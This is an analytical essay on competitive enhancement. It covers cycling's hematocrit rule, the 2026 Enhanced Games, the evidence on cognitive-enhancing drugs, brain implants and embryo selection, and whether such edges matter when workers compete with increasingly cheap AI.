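Training at altitude does not produce such low values, and the illnesses that do would keep a rider from competing. Zorzoli concludes that some riders had switched to transfusions, or to small doses of EPO well before a race. They probably switched more because of the new urine test for EPO than because of the hematocrit limit, which had been in force for six years. The UCI responded with further limits, including one in 2004 on the OFF-score and one in 2005 on very low counts of new cells.

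Verbruggen, the UCI's former president, defends the UCI's hematocrit limit in *The Health Tests*. He says it was meant to combat EPO all along, but the UCI had to call it a health rule because a high hematocrit doesn't prove doping. He says riders could not each have their own limit because a rider could take EPO before the first measurement and register a false "natural" level. The tests also helped the UCI choose whom to test for drugs. Zorzoli describes one athlete who never failed a drug test but was once stopped from racing. The athlete's blood values then dropped to the normal range.

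CIRC thinks the rule probably prevented deaths. This is plausible because blood with a hematocrit of 49 percent is thinner than blood at 60 percent, but there is no count of lives saved. Verbruggen can't rule out that EPO killed riders, but he knows of no evidence that it did. He says investigations into the sudden deaths of Dutch riders found heart problems in some cases and no cause in others. Most of the suspected deaths came in the late 1980s, years before the rule, so the absence of such deaths later is weak evidence that the rule worked. The stroke study is better evidence, although its subjects were not professional cyclists.

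Cycling did not test the whole proposal, because EPO remained illegal. Riders who stayed under 50 percent still had to hide what they took, and the rule did not cover the growth hormone and testosterone that French border officers found in the Festina car a year later. A sport that allowed EPO openly could have let doctors supervise its use, but it would still have needed a way to deal with the other drugs.

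### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games, the first large competition to openly allow performance-enhancing drugs, took place in Las Vegas on May 24, 2026. Forty-two athletes competed in swimming, sprinting, weightlifting and strongman events. A win paid $250,000, and beating an official world record paid another $1 million. Athletes could use drugs that American regulators had approved for medical use, or compete without any.

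The company behind the event, Enhanced Group, published the share of its drug-using athletes who took each kind of drug:

| Drug | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Testosterone | 91% |
| Growth hormone | 79% |
| Stimulants such as Adderall | 62% |
| Drugs that alter metabolism | 50% |
| EPO | 41% |
| Anabolic steroids | 29% |

The roster lists 39 athletes as enhanced, but no whole number out of 39 comes to 91 percent. The figures fit a group of 34, so they may leave out some enhanced athletes. The share for EPO is surprising, because it mainly helps endurance and no race lasted much more than a minute. Some athletes may have overestimated its benefits, or used it to get through harder training.

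One swimmer, Kristian Gkolomeev of Greece, beat an official world record. He swam the 50-meter freestyle in 20.81 seconds, about a third of one percent faster than Cameron McEvoy's record of 20.88. Gkolomeev wore a type of suit that ordinary competitions ban, and his time does not count as an official record.

The athletes who said they were undoped attracted more attention. Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026) reports that three of them won events. Their results against the best enhanced athlete in each race were as follows:

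| Event | Undoped athlete | Best enhanced rival |
|---|---|---|
| Men's 100 m sprint | Fred Kerley, 9.97 | Emmanuel Matadi, 10.05 |
| Women's 100 m sprint | Tristan Evelyn, 11.25 | Shania Collins, 11.43 |
| Men's 50 m backstroke | Hunter Armstrong, 24.21 | Shane Ryan, 25.23 |
| Men's 100 m freestyle | Hunter Armstrong, 48.09 | Kristian Gkolomeev, 46.60 |

Evelyn said the result "proves that winning takes more than chemistry". That is true, but it doesn't follow that the drugs had no effect.

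### What one competition can show

Athletes chose whether to take drugs, and the strongest had the most reason to abstain. Demas notes that the three undoped winners wanted to remain eligible for the Olympics. Kerley, who had already won Olympic medals in the 100 meters, plans to compete at the 2028 Games. Athletes past their best had much less to lose by doping. The median age of the enhanced athletes was 32, while the undoped winners were 25, 28 and 31. A drug could therefore have made every user faster and still left most of them slower than Kerley.

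The field was also weak. The slowest man in the 100-meter sprint ran 10.87 seconds, which would have placed fourth in a Toronto school final, according to the CBC's Morgan Campbell. Beating such rivals isn't much evidence that drugs do or don't help.

Personal bests are more informative, because they compare athletes with themselves. The organizers counted 21 by 13 athletes, while Front Office Sports gives the total as 13. Most competitors set none. Megan Romano, at 35, swam faster than she had at 22, and Emily Barclay took two seconds off her best time in the 100-meter freestyle. Age doesn't easily explain improvements like these. But swimmers also had the faster suits, and some athletes had salaried contracts and an unusually large prize to train for.

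Other circumstances could have hidden a real benefit. Cody Miller, who won both breaststroke events, said he took testosterone, growth hormone and the steroid oxandrolone in the eight weeks before the Games. A longer program might have done more for him. The East German records, which follow one shot-putter on and off steroids, are better evidence of what a drug can do. In Las Vegas, nobody assigned the drugs at random, and there was no comparison group with the same suits, training and pay.

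The Games provide evidence that enhanced athletes can lose to undoped ones and that allowing drugs doesn't automatically produce a string of records. They don't show how much the drugs helped. The sports psychologist Ian Boardley argued in The BMJ that the limited gains made the risks even harder to justify. The results support his argument less than they seem to, because the event can't measure the gains.

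It provides even less evidence about safety. Even if none of the 39 enhanced athletes had suffered serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still have been as high as 7 percent, by the usual statistical standard. Damage to the heart or liver may also take years to appear. Demas adds that the organizers often did not disclose what individual athletes took, so outsiders can't check the promise of strict medical supervision.

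The strongman Hafþór Júlíus Björnsson said he had to give up three steroids to compete, and that he took testosterone and three other steroids. Two of these, oxymetholone and fluoxymesterone, belong to a class of oral drugs that can injure the liver. *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction*, a reply to Demas's attack on the Games, accepts that this danger is real when people use steroids without supervision. Medical approval means that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for certain patients, so it doesn't show that the drug is safe for a healthy man trying to lift 515 kilograms.

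The Enhanced Games differ greatly from the system of health limits that Savulescu and colleagues proposed in 2004, which would have kept steroids banned, so the Games' failures are only weak evidence against such a system. Demas goes too far in saying that the Games undermine the argument that enhancement makes sport fairer. Unequal access to good doctors is a serious concern for that argument, but the event did not measure that access.

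The Games also can't show whether allowing enhancement would start a race to enhance. They were held once, and athletes could skip them and still compete in ordinary sport. The undoped winners also had a reason not to take the drugs, because they would have faced punishment under Olympic rules. That reason would disappear if every competition allowed the drugs.

### Prize money and products for the public

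Money seems to have drawn many athletes to Las Vegas. The British swimmer Ben Proud won $522,000 there, after receiving no prize money for his silver medal at the 2024 Olympics. April Henning, who studies doping at Heriot-Watt University, said the debate had focused on drugs and missed the "financial reality that drove athletes" to take part.

Demas cites the philosopher Hyde's argument that such payments weaken consent, as a large fee might in a risky medical trial. This challenges Savulescu and Foddy's comparison, which used prize money as its example of an offer that coerces no one. An athlete who refuses $1 million loses nothing, but the offer may persuade someone who can't pay the rent to accept a risk that a richer athlete would turn down. Similarly, cyclists with few other prospects found it harder to leave their sport.

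Enhanced Group also sells supplements and other performance products to the public, and planned to offer online medical consultations. It advertised its products between events at the Games. Its chief executive, Max Martin, told Front Office Sports that the Games could change athletes' lives and asked, "why not extend this to broader society?" Many journalists concluded that the Games were mainly an advertisement.

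Enhanced Group's shares fell from $9.70 at the close on May 8, when the company went public, to $5.36 just after the Games. By July 17 they were at about $3.08, according to FinancialContent's *Enhanced Group Inc. Class A Common Stock (NYSE:ENHA) Stock Quote* (2026). In September Enhanced Group (2026) announced a plan to merge every ten shares into one, which raises the share price without making the company worth more. Schwenger (2026), in *Enhanced Group übernimmt DEAG*, reported in November that the company was expanding into concerts by acquiring 77 percent of the German promoter DEAG.

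The fall in the share price reflects doubts about the business, which might have struggled even if the drugs worked well. It doesn't mean the public has no interest in enhancement. A company that sells these products also doesn't need its customers to get ahead of one another, and neither did the doctor who treated rival cyclists.

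## What current enhancements do for mental work

The drug EPO improved cyclists' endurance by around 10 percent, and riders who refused it fell behind. A similar race could develop in mental work only if something gave healthy people an edge, or if people at least believed it did. The main candidates are prescription drugs, devices that connect the brain to a computer, and genetic methods for having more intelligent children. The evidence is by far the best for prescription drugs, and it suggests they give a small edge that depends on the task.

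### How much the drugs help

A cognitive enhancer is a drug or device that healthy people use to improve attention, memory or other mental abilities. The prescription drugs that people most often use this way are methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), amphetamine (the active ingredient of Adderall) and modafinil. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate and amphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day.

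*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared one of these drugs with a placebo in healthy people who weren't short of sleep. It measured each effect as the average score on the drug minus the average score on placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

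| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Clearest benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), resisting automatic responses (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | Updating information held in memory (0.28) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | None found | None found |

An effect of 0.21 would move an average person from the 50th to the 58th percentile. If the benefit carried over to work and one of two randomly chosen workers took methylphenidate, that worker would outperform the other about 56 percent of the time, instead of 50 percent. In the two-athlete model, a drug that weak is worth taking only if its price, side effects and risk of punishment together amount to less than 6 percent of the prize. For someone trying to keep a job that pays $80,000, that limit is $4,800 counting only one year's salary, so a cheap pill could still be worth taking.

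A small edge also matters more when very few people succeed. If an employer hires only the top 1 percent of applicants, an effect of 0.21 raises an average applicant's chance from 1 in 100 to about 1.7 in 100. This assumes the drug helps strong performers as much as everyone else, which may be wrong.

Roberts and colleagues made choices that favored the drugs. When a study tested several doses, they used the highest, and when it tested people at several times, they used the results from around the drug's peak in the blood. They also left out 22 papers because they could not get the figures they needed. If those papers mostly found no benefit, the true effects are smaller than the pooled results suggest. The pooled results are for single doses, so they can't show whether the benefit lasts for someone who takes the drug every working day.

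Other reviews are somewhat more favorable. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015) combined studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine and found that the drugs improved recall after a delay, with an effect size of 0.45. It found no clear effect on working memory, which holds information while a person uses it. Another pooled analysis, summarized by Roberts and colleagues, found no benefit for planning or decision making. An analyst who has to memorize new regulations might therefore gain more than one who has to decide how to apply them.

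Early estimates were much higher. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites one of 1.4 for methylphenidate, more than three times the later estimate for recall. It concludes that drugs are no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training. This is encouraging for workers who want to improve without drugs, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a race to use them, since a rival can both sleep well and take a drug.

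An analysis by Repantis and colleagues found that modafinil improved wakefulness, memory and reasoning more in people who had missed sleep than in people who were rested. Competition between workers might therefore be over hours worked rather than ability, with people taking the drug to stay productive through a second shift.

### A test with hard problems

Most laboratory tests are much simpler than office work. *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (2015) found that modafinil's benefits were more consistent on complex tasks. But when Bowman, Coghill and colleagues tested all three drugs on harder problems in *Not so smart?* (2023), they found that people worked more on the drugs and achieved slightly less.

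The study used the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms. A lamp weighs 6 kilograms and is worth $9, while two boxes each weigh 5 kilograms and are worth $7. The lamp has the highest value per kilogram, but it leaves no room for a box. The best choice is both boxes, worth $14. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible selections, so trying them at random is a poor strategy.

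Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 visited the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. At each visit they took a capsule containing 30 milligrams of methylphenidate, 15 milligrams of dextroamphetamine, 200 milligrams of modafinil or a placebo. Everyone took all four in an order that the researchers varied, and neither the participants nor the staff knew which was which. Ninety minutes after taking the capsule, each participant worked on eight knapsack problems with 10 or 12 items, attempting each problem twice with up to four minutes per attempt. The screen kept a running total of weight and value, so the difficulty was more in choosing items than in doing arithmetic.

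| Compared with placebo | Extra time per attempt | Extra moves per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 29 seconds | 6.1 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 19 seconds | 7.2 |
| Modafinil | 9 seconds (could be chance) | 1.9 (could be chance) |

Participants solved each problem by putting items into a knapsack or taking them out. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with a placebo. Despite the extra work, the drugs made no significant difference to how often participants found the best solution, which they did in about half of all attempts. The average value of their knapsacks was very slightly lower on the drugs.

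Bowman and colleagues also found that participants added less value per move on every drug. Part of this fall occurred because taking more moves lowers the average even when the answer is equally good. Someone who fills a $14 knapsack in 7 moves gains $2 per move, while someone who fills it in 14 moves gains only $1. The first full knapsack that each participant put together is better evidence, because later moves don't affect it. On the drugs, it had fewer items in common with the best solution. Participants seem to have searched less systematically and then spent longer fixing the result.

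Participants who gained more than average per move on placebo tended to gain less than average on each of the drugs, and the reverse was true for weaker participants. Measurement error could weaken the link between people's results on placebo and on a drug, but it wouldn't reverse that link. Oddly, however, people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, and vice versa, even though the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. The experiment had only 40 participants, so someone should repeat it before relying on this pattern.

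If the drugs do make the strongest performers worse, the best analysts would have a selfish reason to abstain, and the pressure to take them would fall mainly on colleagues who were already struggling. This differs from Berentsen's model, in which doping helps an underdog more than a favorite but never makes the favorite slower.

The experiment is a limited guide to how the drugs affect people at work. None of the participants had taken psychiatric drugs before, and the doses were at the high end of what doctors prescribe. Regular users may find a dose that suits them better. The four-minute puzzles also can't show how the drugs affect people after hours of dull work, when the ability to keep going may matter more than the quality of each decision.

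### Why people feel sharper

Users' impressions are much more positive than the test results. In a placebo-controlled experiment reported in *Cognitive Enhancement With Stimulants*, Adderall didn't improve healthy people's memory, self-control, creativity or scores on a standardized achievement test, but participants believed it had helped them more than the placebo had.

One explanation is that the drugs make people more willing to work, and that this feels like being better at it. In *Enhancement stimulants*, Ilieva and Farah (2013) asked 40 American students who had used ADHD drugs without having the disorder to rate the effects on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no effect. The students rated the effect on attention highest, at 6.3, followed by energy, alertness and motivation, all at about 6.2. They gave memory 5.2, intelligence 5.0 and creativity 4.5. The sample was small, and ten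 of the students had used the drugs just once, but the ratings match what other users have told interviewers. One said of Adderall that "on it, I don't mind doing work."

Laboratory experiments have found similar effects on motivation. Ilieva and Farah describe one in which people rated a math task as more interesting after taking methylphenidate. In another, people could choose an easy button-pressing task for a small reward or a tiring one for a larger but uncertain reward. Amphetamine made them choose the tiring task more often.

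Participants in most tests of memory and attention earn the same amount whatever their score, and motivation has little room to affect the results. The drugs could therefore help more at work than the pooled results suggest. An analyst with 200 routine claims to check might get through more of them, but one trying to work out why a pricing model has failed might just spend longer on the wrong approach, as Bowman and colleagues' participants did.

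Users may keep an inflated opinion of the drug even after trying it, because they can feel the energy but can't compare their work with what they would have done on a placebo. As in sport, people's beliefs about what a drug does can start a race to use it. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* points out that the media have called these drugs "brain steroids", which greatly exaggerates their effects.

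### Who takes them and why

Bielefeld University's *70 per cent took substances to enhance cognitive performance* (2024) describes a representative survey of more than 22,000 people in Germany. The 70 percent figure comes mostly from coffee and other caffeinated drinks, which 62 percent of adults had used to improve their mental performance within a year. Only 3.7 percent had used prescription drugs for that purpose without a medical need, and nearly three in ten of them had done so at least 40 times.

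Surveys of German workers give similar figures. *Associations Between the Big Five Personality Traits and the Non-Medical Use* reports that nearly 3 percent of more than 6,000 randomly selected employees had ever taken prescription drugs to support their mental performance. *Pharmacological Neuroenhancement* reports higher rates from a health insurer, 5 percent in 2009 and almost 7 percent in 2015. This is some evidence of an increase, but any increase came years before AI could do much office work.

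Estimates for students vary more. A 2025 survey in Israel, *What Drives the Non-Medical Use of Stimulants Among College Students?*, found that 22 percent of students used stimulants, but only about 4 percent took them without a prescription. In *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as "study drugs"*, Jones and Newton (2024) judged reported use in Britain to be low and the evidence of an increase inconclusive. *The Use and Impact of Cognitive Enhancers among University Students* reports a survey of 2,569 German students which estimated that 20 percent had used cognitive-enhancing drugs within a year. That survey used the randomized response method, so students may have answered more honestly, but it may also have counted more kinds of drugs.

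The reasons people give for using enhancements are only partly consistent with competition. Bielefeld University lists stress, deadlines and the urge to improve performance. In the insurer's 2009 survey, half of the users said they wanted to improve their mood, and 43 percent wanted to reduce anxiety. Stress and anxiety can come from competition at work, but also from a bad manager or a parent's illness.

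*Effort–Reward Imbalance at Work and Prescription Drug Misuse* comes closest to addressing the worry about an enhancement race. It estimates that 1.8 million people in Germany misuse prescription drugs for mental performance each year, about 400,000 of them relatively often. It warns that people who learn of a colleague's use may feel pushed to follow "in order to keep up", and cites some evidence for this. But its own results link misuse to excessive commitment to work, and overcommitted people might take drugs even if no colleague did.

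Willingness to take the drugs could also grow faster than use. *Pharmacological Neuroenhancement in the Field of Economics* reports a poll of 954 readers of the business newspaper Handelsblatt, in which 12.6 percent said they would consider a prescription drug. The drugs are also not hard to find. *Prescribing Practices, Motivations, and Behaviors Contributing to Prescription Stimulant Misuse* reports that at one medical school, a fifth of the students who weren't taking stimulants had been offered them. That survey listed motives such as concentration and exam results, but not keeping up with classmates. Asking users whether they would stop if their rivals did would be a better test of competitive pressure.

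### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. In Neuralink's version, a surgical robot inserts flexible threads with electrodes into the brain, and an implant in the skull records the activity of nearby cells. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's trials. In November 2026 the company announced that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which companies use to support an application for approval. The FDA has not approved the implant for sale.

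All the human trials on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page are for people with serious disabilities. One lets people with paralysis control a computer or robotic arm, and another tries to turn brain signals into words for people who have lost much of their speech. A third, which has not started, aims to restore some vision. Noland Arbaugh says on the page that he found work through Neuralink, but healthy workers can already use a computer without an implant.

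These devices are slower than a mouse or ordinary speech, which also helps explain why healthy workers don't want them yet. In 2024 Neuralink reported that Arbaugh had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, which is like picking the right square out of 256 every second. Neuralink's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. In 2023 a team at Stanford decoded a paralyzed woman's attempted speech at 62 words per minute, while people normally talk at around 150.

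A faster brain implant would not by itself improve thinking. Reading the signals for hand movements or speech helps people express what they have already decided, as a better keyboard would, but it doesn't improve their memory or judgment. Neuralink's trials don't enroll healthy people, so they can't show that its implant improves a healthy person's cognition, and no rival has shown this for its own device.

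Several companies hope to build brain interfaces that don't require surgery, which would make it easier to find healthy customers. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, raised about $250 million in January 2026 to develop interfaces that use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in the brain. Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound (Constantin 2026, *'The pieces are finally in place'*). Subsense plans an interface that uses nanoparticles, which would enter through the nose, according to Oreskovic. These plans and investments are evidence of interest, but not of any benefit.

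China has moved faster on approval. 钱 (2026), in *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车”*, reported in July that Neuracle had the only implantable interface approved by China's regulator. Gestala, which had raised 570 million yuan within six months of its founding, was developing an ultrasound device for chronic pain and hoped to get it registered in the first half of 2028. Its chief executive plans to move from medical devices to home devices and then to consumer electronics. The technology could reach healthy workers that way, but relieving pain is little evidence that it would help them think.

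### Choosing or editing embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos and must choose which to transfer to the womb. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as intelligence. Selection raises the odds of having a child with the variants the parents prefer, without changing any embryo.

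The average gain in IQ is roughly *k* × 15 × √(*v*/2). Here *v* is the share of the variation in IQ between people that the score predicts, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The formula divides *v* by two because embryos from the same parents vary less than unrelated people do. The value of *k* is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

| Variation that the score predicts | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 20 embryos |
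|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 20% | 5.5 points | 7.3 points | 8.9 points |

Better scores help more than extra embryos do. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selection would add about 2.5 IQ points with the scores then available. Scores have improved since, but the figures in the table are still optimistic for many couples. The embryo with the highest score may not lead to a birth. Scores also predict less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original genetic studies. Some of their apparent accuracy comes from differences between families' circumstances, which don't help parents choose among their own embryos.

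An average gain also predicts little about any one child. If selection adds 4 points on average, the selected child would outscore a sibling from a randomly chosen embryo only about 60 percent of the time, because siblings differ so much.

In 2025 two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were selling predictions of embryos' intelligence for about $6,000 to $50,000, on top of the cost of IVF. No child selected this way is old enough to have a job. An embryo chosen at the end of 2026 would become a 22-year-old graduate in 2049, so the parents have to guess which abilities employers will reward then.

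Gene editing could in principle go further, because it isn't limited to the variants that the parents pass on. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most with tiny effects, and scientists often don't know which variant in a stretch of DNA is responsible. Changing a few of them would probably achieve less than choosing among ten embryos, though there is no reliable estimate of how much editing could raise intelligence. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the embryos of twins born in 2018 to try to protect them from HIV, and a court sentenced him to prison. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe.

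### Why evolution has not done it already

Bostrom and Sandberg ask why humans haven't already evolved a proposed improvement, which is a way to look for drawbacks that short studies would miss. An updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), gives three kinds of reassuring answer: the environment may have changed, evolution may have been unable to produce the trait, or people may value something that natural selection doesn't favor, such as contraception. If none of these applies, an apparently easy improvement probably has a large hidden drawback.

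Stimulants fit the first answer fairly well. A hunter-gatherer who concentrated on one thing for hours might not have noticed a predator, while an office worker can safely ignore the surroundings. Methylphenidate and amphetamine shift attention away from relaxed wandering and toward sustained focus. They might therefore impair work that depends on noticing something unexpected or dropping a bad approach. The less systematic searches in Bowman and colleagues' experiment are consistent with that possibility.

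Bostrom and colleagues say the second answer applies to an implant only if evolution could not have produced the same benefit by other means. Evolution could not have built silicon chips, but it could have given people a somewhat better memory without them. An implant that improved memory might therefore still upset a useful balance, for example by keeping people from forgetting things that no longer matter.

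Some beneficial gene variants are rare because evolution is slow. A recessive variant that raises reproductive success by 0.1 percent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. Other variants involve trade-offs. One variant of the gene for apolipoprotein E raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces diarrhea in childhood and may help the developing brain. Parents who selected embryos for early mental development could unknowingly favor a variant like that. Choosing among a couple's own embryos should carry less of this risk than heavy gene editing, because it produces combinations of genes that could have occurred naturally.

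Some traits result from competition within a species. Peacocks grow enormous tails because peahens prefer them, although the species would probably be better off if all the males had smaller ones. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that peafowl might agree to trim them all if they could. Evolution is therefore no guide to what is good for a group, even when it has worked well for each individual.

The test's main weakness is that people can invent a plausible story about ancestral life for almost any proposal. The test is useful for deciding which side effects to study, but it can't replace the studies. It also doesn't cover risks unrelated to evolution, such as an infection after brain surgery.

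### Comparing gains, delays and risks

The drugs' known side effects include nausea, high blood pressure, sleep problems and addiction. In the medical school survey, 11 of 29 students who took stimulants on prescription reported heart palpitations, but the survey had no placebo group. Bowman and colleagues excluded anyone with a heart condition, but someone who buys pills from a colleague may take them without checking for one.

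| | Gain for a healthy person | Delay | Reversibility | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate or modafinil | About 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on tests, with possible losses on hard problems | Hours | High, unless the user becomes dependent | Poor sleep, high blood pressure, addiction |
| Brain implant | None shown | Years, since current trials are for patients | Removal requires more surgery | Bleeding, infection, device failure |
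| Interface without surgery | None shown | Unknown | Probably high for a headset, unclear for nanoparticles | Mostly unknown |
| Embryo selection | Perhaps 2 to 5 IQ points on average, or 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations | About 20 years | None | Risks of IVF, unwanted effects of the selected genes |
| Gene editing | Unknown | More than 20 years | None, and later generations can inherit the changes | Unintended changes to DNA |

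The drugs are the only current enhancement that today's workers could use to compete with each other. An analyst who learns that colleagues take modafinil could start within days, and could stop just as quickly if they stopped. Embryo selection offers a gain of similar size in theory, but the competitors would be parents, who can't reverse their choice if other parents stop or if the jobs disappear.

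## Competing at work when machines keep improving

The value of a small edge depends on the competitor. The insurance analyst competes with software for tasks such as checking claims, and with colleagues for whatever jobs the software leaves. A pill that slightly improves the analyst's performance can be useless against the software but still decide who gets a job among colleagues.

### Substitutes and complements

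Economists call a machine a substitute for a skill if improving the machine makes the skill worth less, and a complement if it makes the skill worth more. A calculator is a substitute for mental arithmetic and a complement to knowing which calculation to do.

Suppose the analyst spends 50 minutes gathering the facts of each claim and 10 minutes deciding it, and so completes 8 claims in an eight-hour day. A pill that lets the analyst make decisions a fifth faster raises this to only 8.2 claims, because deciding takes up so little of the day. If software then takes over the fact-gathering, the analyst decides 48 claims a day without the pill and between 57 and 58 with it, so the pill now adds nearly ten claims a day instead of about a quarter of one. A pill that sped up fact-gathering would have helped more before the software arrived but would now have no effect.

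The number of claims may not rise, though. If the insurer receives 480 a day, it needed 60 analysts before the software and needs 10 now. The software is a substitute for the fifty who lose their jobs and a complement to the ten who stay. If the insurer keeps the fastest, all sixty have a reason to take the pill, but as in the many-player doping game, much of the advantage cancels out once rivals take it too. The insurer would also need only nine analysts to decide all 480 claims if they were all on the pill.

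Competing with software is different from competing with colleagues. If nobody will pay a person more for a task than the software costs, an analyst isn't harmed when a colleague takes an enhancement drug, because the price of the task would be the same if every colleague abstained. Workers in this position may be desperate enough to take drugs, but they aren't in an enhancement race with each other. A pact to abstain would protect their health but wouldn't raise anyone's pay.

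### If pay fell as fast as the cost of AI

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's model o3 scored 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

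Suppose pay for a fully automatable task fell at the same rate. The analyst checks 10 claims an hour at $4 each, and a pill raises the number to 12, so hourly pay rises from $40 to $48. After 26 days, pay per claim has fallen to $3.33, and the analyst on the pill earns $40 an hour again. After a year, pay per claim is 31 cents, and the analyst earns $3.69 an hour with the pill and $3.08 without it.

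In general, an enhancement that multiplies output by *g* offsets 365 × ln *g* ÷ ln *f* days of price decline, where *f* is the factor by which the price falls each year. Doubling the analyst's output would offset 99 days. Other estimates of *f* change these figures, but not by enough to keep the analyst competitive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall at 5- to 10-fold. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls much faster just after AI first reaches a given score and more slowly two years later.

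| Yearly fall in price | Days offset by a 20% gain | Days offset by a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (Epoch AI, score newly reached) | 15 | 59 |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI, average) | 26 | 99 |
| 10-fold (*The Price of Progress*, upper figure) | 29 | 110 |
| 5-fold (*The Price of Progress*, lower figure) | 41 | 157 |
| 4.7-fold (Epoch AI, two years later) | 43 | 163 |

No drug comes close to doubling what people can do. If methylphenidate's small effect on tests raised the analyst's output by 4 percent, the gain would offset less than six days of machine improvement.

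Taking the pill could still be rational. Suppose another job pays $15 an hour. The analyst should switch to it after 140 days without the pill, or after 166 days with it. At 2,000 working hours a year, the pill is worth about $4,100 in total, which is a good return on a cheap drug but a very poor one on brain surgery, from which the analyst might still be recovering when it was time to switch.

### Why a benchmark cost is not a wage

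Pay won't follow that curve, partly because people were already far more expensive than the machine when the curve began. Suppose an expert earns $60 an hour and answers six of those science questions in that time, or $10 a question. At 30 cents a question, o3 was 33 times cheaper when it was released. An employer who needed only answers to such questions would have switched at once, and the later fall to a fraction of a cent would have made no difference to the expert. The wage for a task like that would fall suddenly, and a 20 percent gain would offset none of the loss.

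Few jobs, however, consist of exam questions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which the group gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, including the two that top its index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI is a single employer with unusually technical work, but the test is better evidence about hiring than a benchmark score because it measures roughly what a manager would want to know before leaving a post unfilled. The result suggests that Epoch AI would still have reason to hire people for those tasks, however cheap the models became.

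Using AI also involves costs beyond the price of each answer. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that open-ended work includes retries, checks and a person to approve the output before it is used, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Another, Nils Lehr, pointed out that AI companies run at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the drop in prices. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

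The 26-day figure is therefore best treated as describing one extreme case, in which a machine can do the whole task and pay falls with the machine's cost. In a job that AI can't yet do alone, pay may not fall for years. The analyst's fact-gathering might lose nearly all its value while the salary stays the same, because the insurer is paying for the decisions.

### What a brain adds to a hybrid

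Musk hopes that people will avoid competing with AI by merging with it. A worker with an implant would be partly machine and would gain from every improvement in AI. In June 2026 the OpenAI staff member known as roon disagreed, arguing that a biological brain would add little to such a hybrid. If so, an employer could use the machine part alone, and the implant would not protect the worker's job.

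Nobody has tested such hybrids, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with ordinary AI tools. Interpreting the results requires distinguishing two kinds of success, which *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on chess, calls augmentation and synergy. Augmentation means that the team of person and AI beats the person alone, and synergy means that it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. A worker who wants to do well in the job cares about augmentation, but an employer deciding whether to have a worker at all should care about synergy.

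*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives a case in which using an AI made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone. People working alone were right 55 percent of the time, people with the AI 69 percent, and the AI alone 73 percent.

That is what we would expect if people overrode the AI roughly at random in about 22 percent of cases. If a drug raised people's accuracy from 55 to 60 percent, the team's accuracy would rise by only about one point, to 70 percent, because their judgment decides so few cases. The employer would gain far more by removing the people than by enhancing them.

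The result could be very different if people knew when to step in. Suppose seven cases in ten are routine, and the AI gets 90 percent of those right but only a third of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is again 73 percent. If a person who is right 55 percent of the time handles just the unusual cases, the team reaches almost 80 percent, even though the person is much less accurate than the AI overall. Enhancing that person also helps more, since any improvement applies to every unusual case.

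On average, real teams have been closer to the first example. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 comparisons from 420 published papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, more than twice the pooled effect of methylphenidate, though on different tasks. Anyone who wants an edge at work may gain more from learning to use AI well than from taking a drug. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

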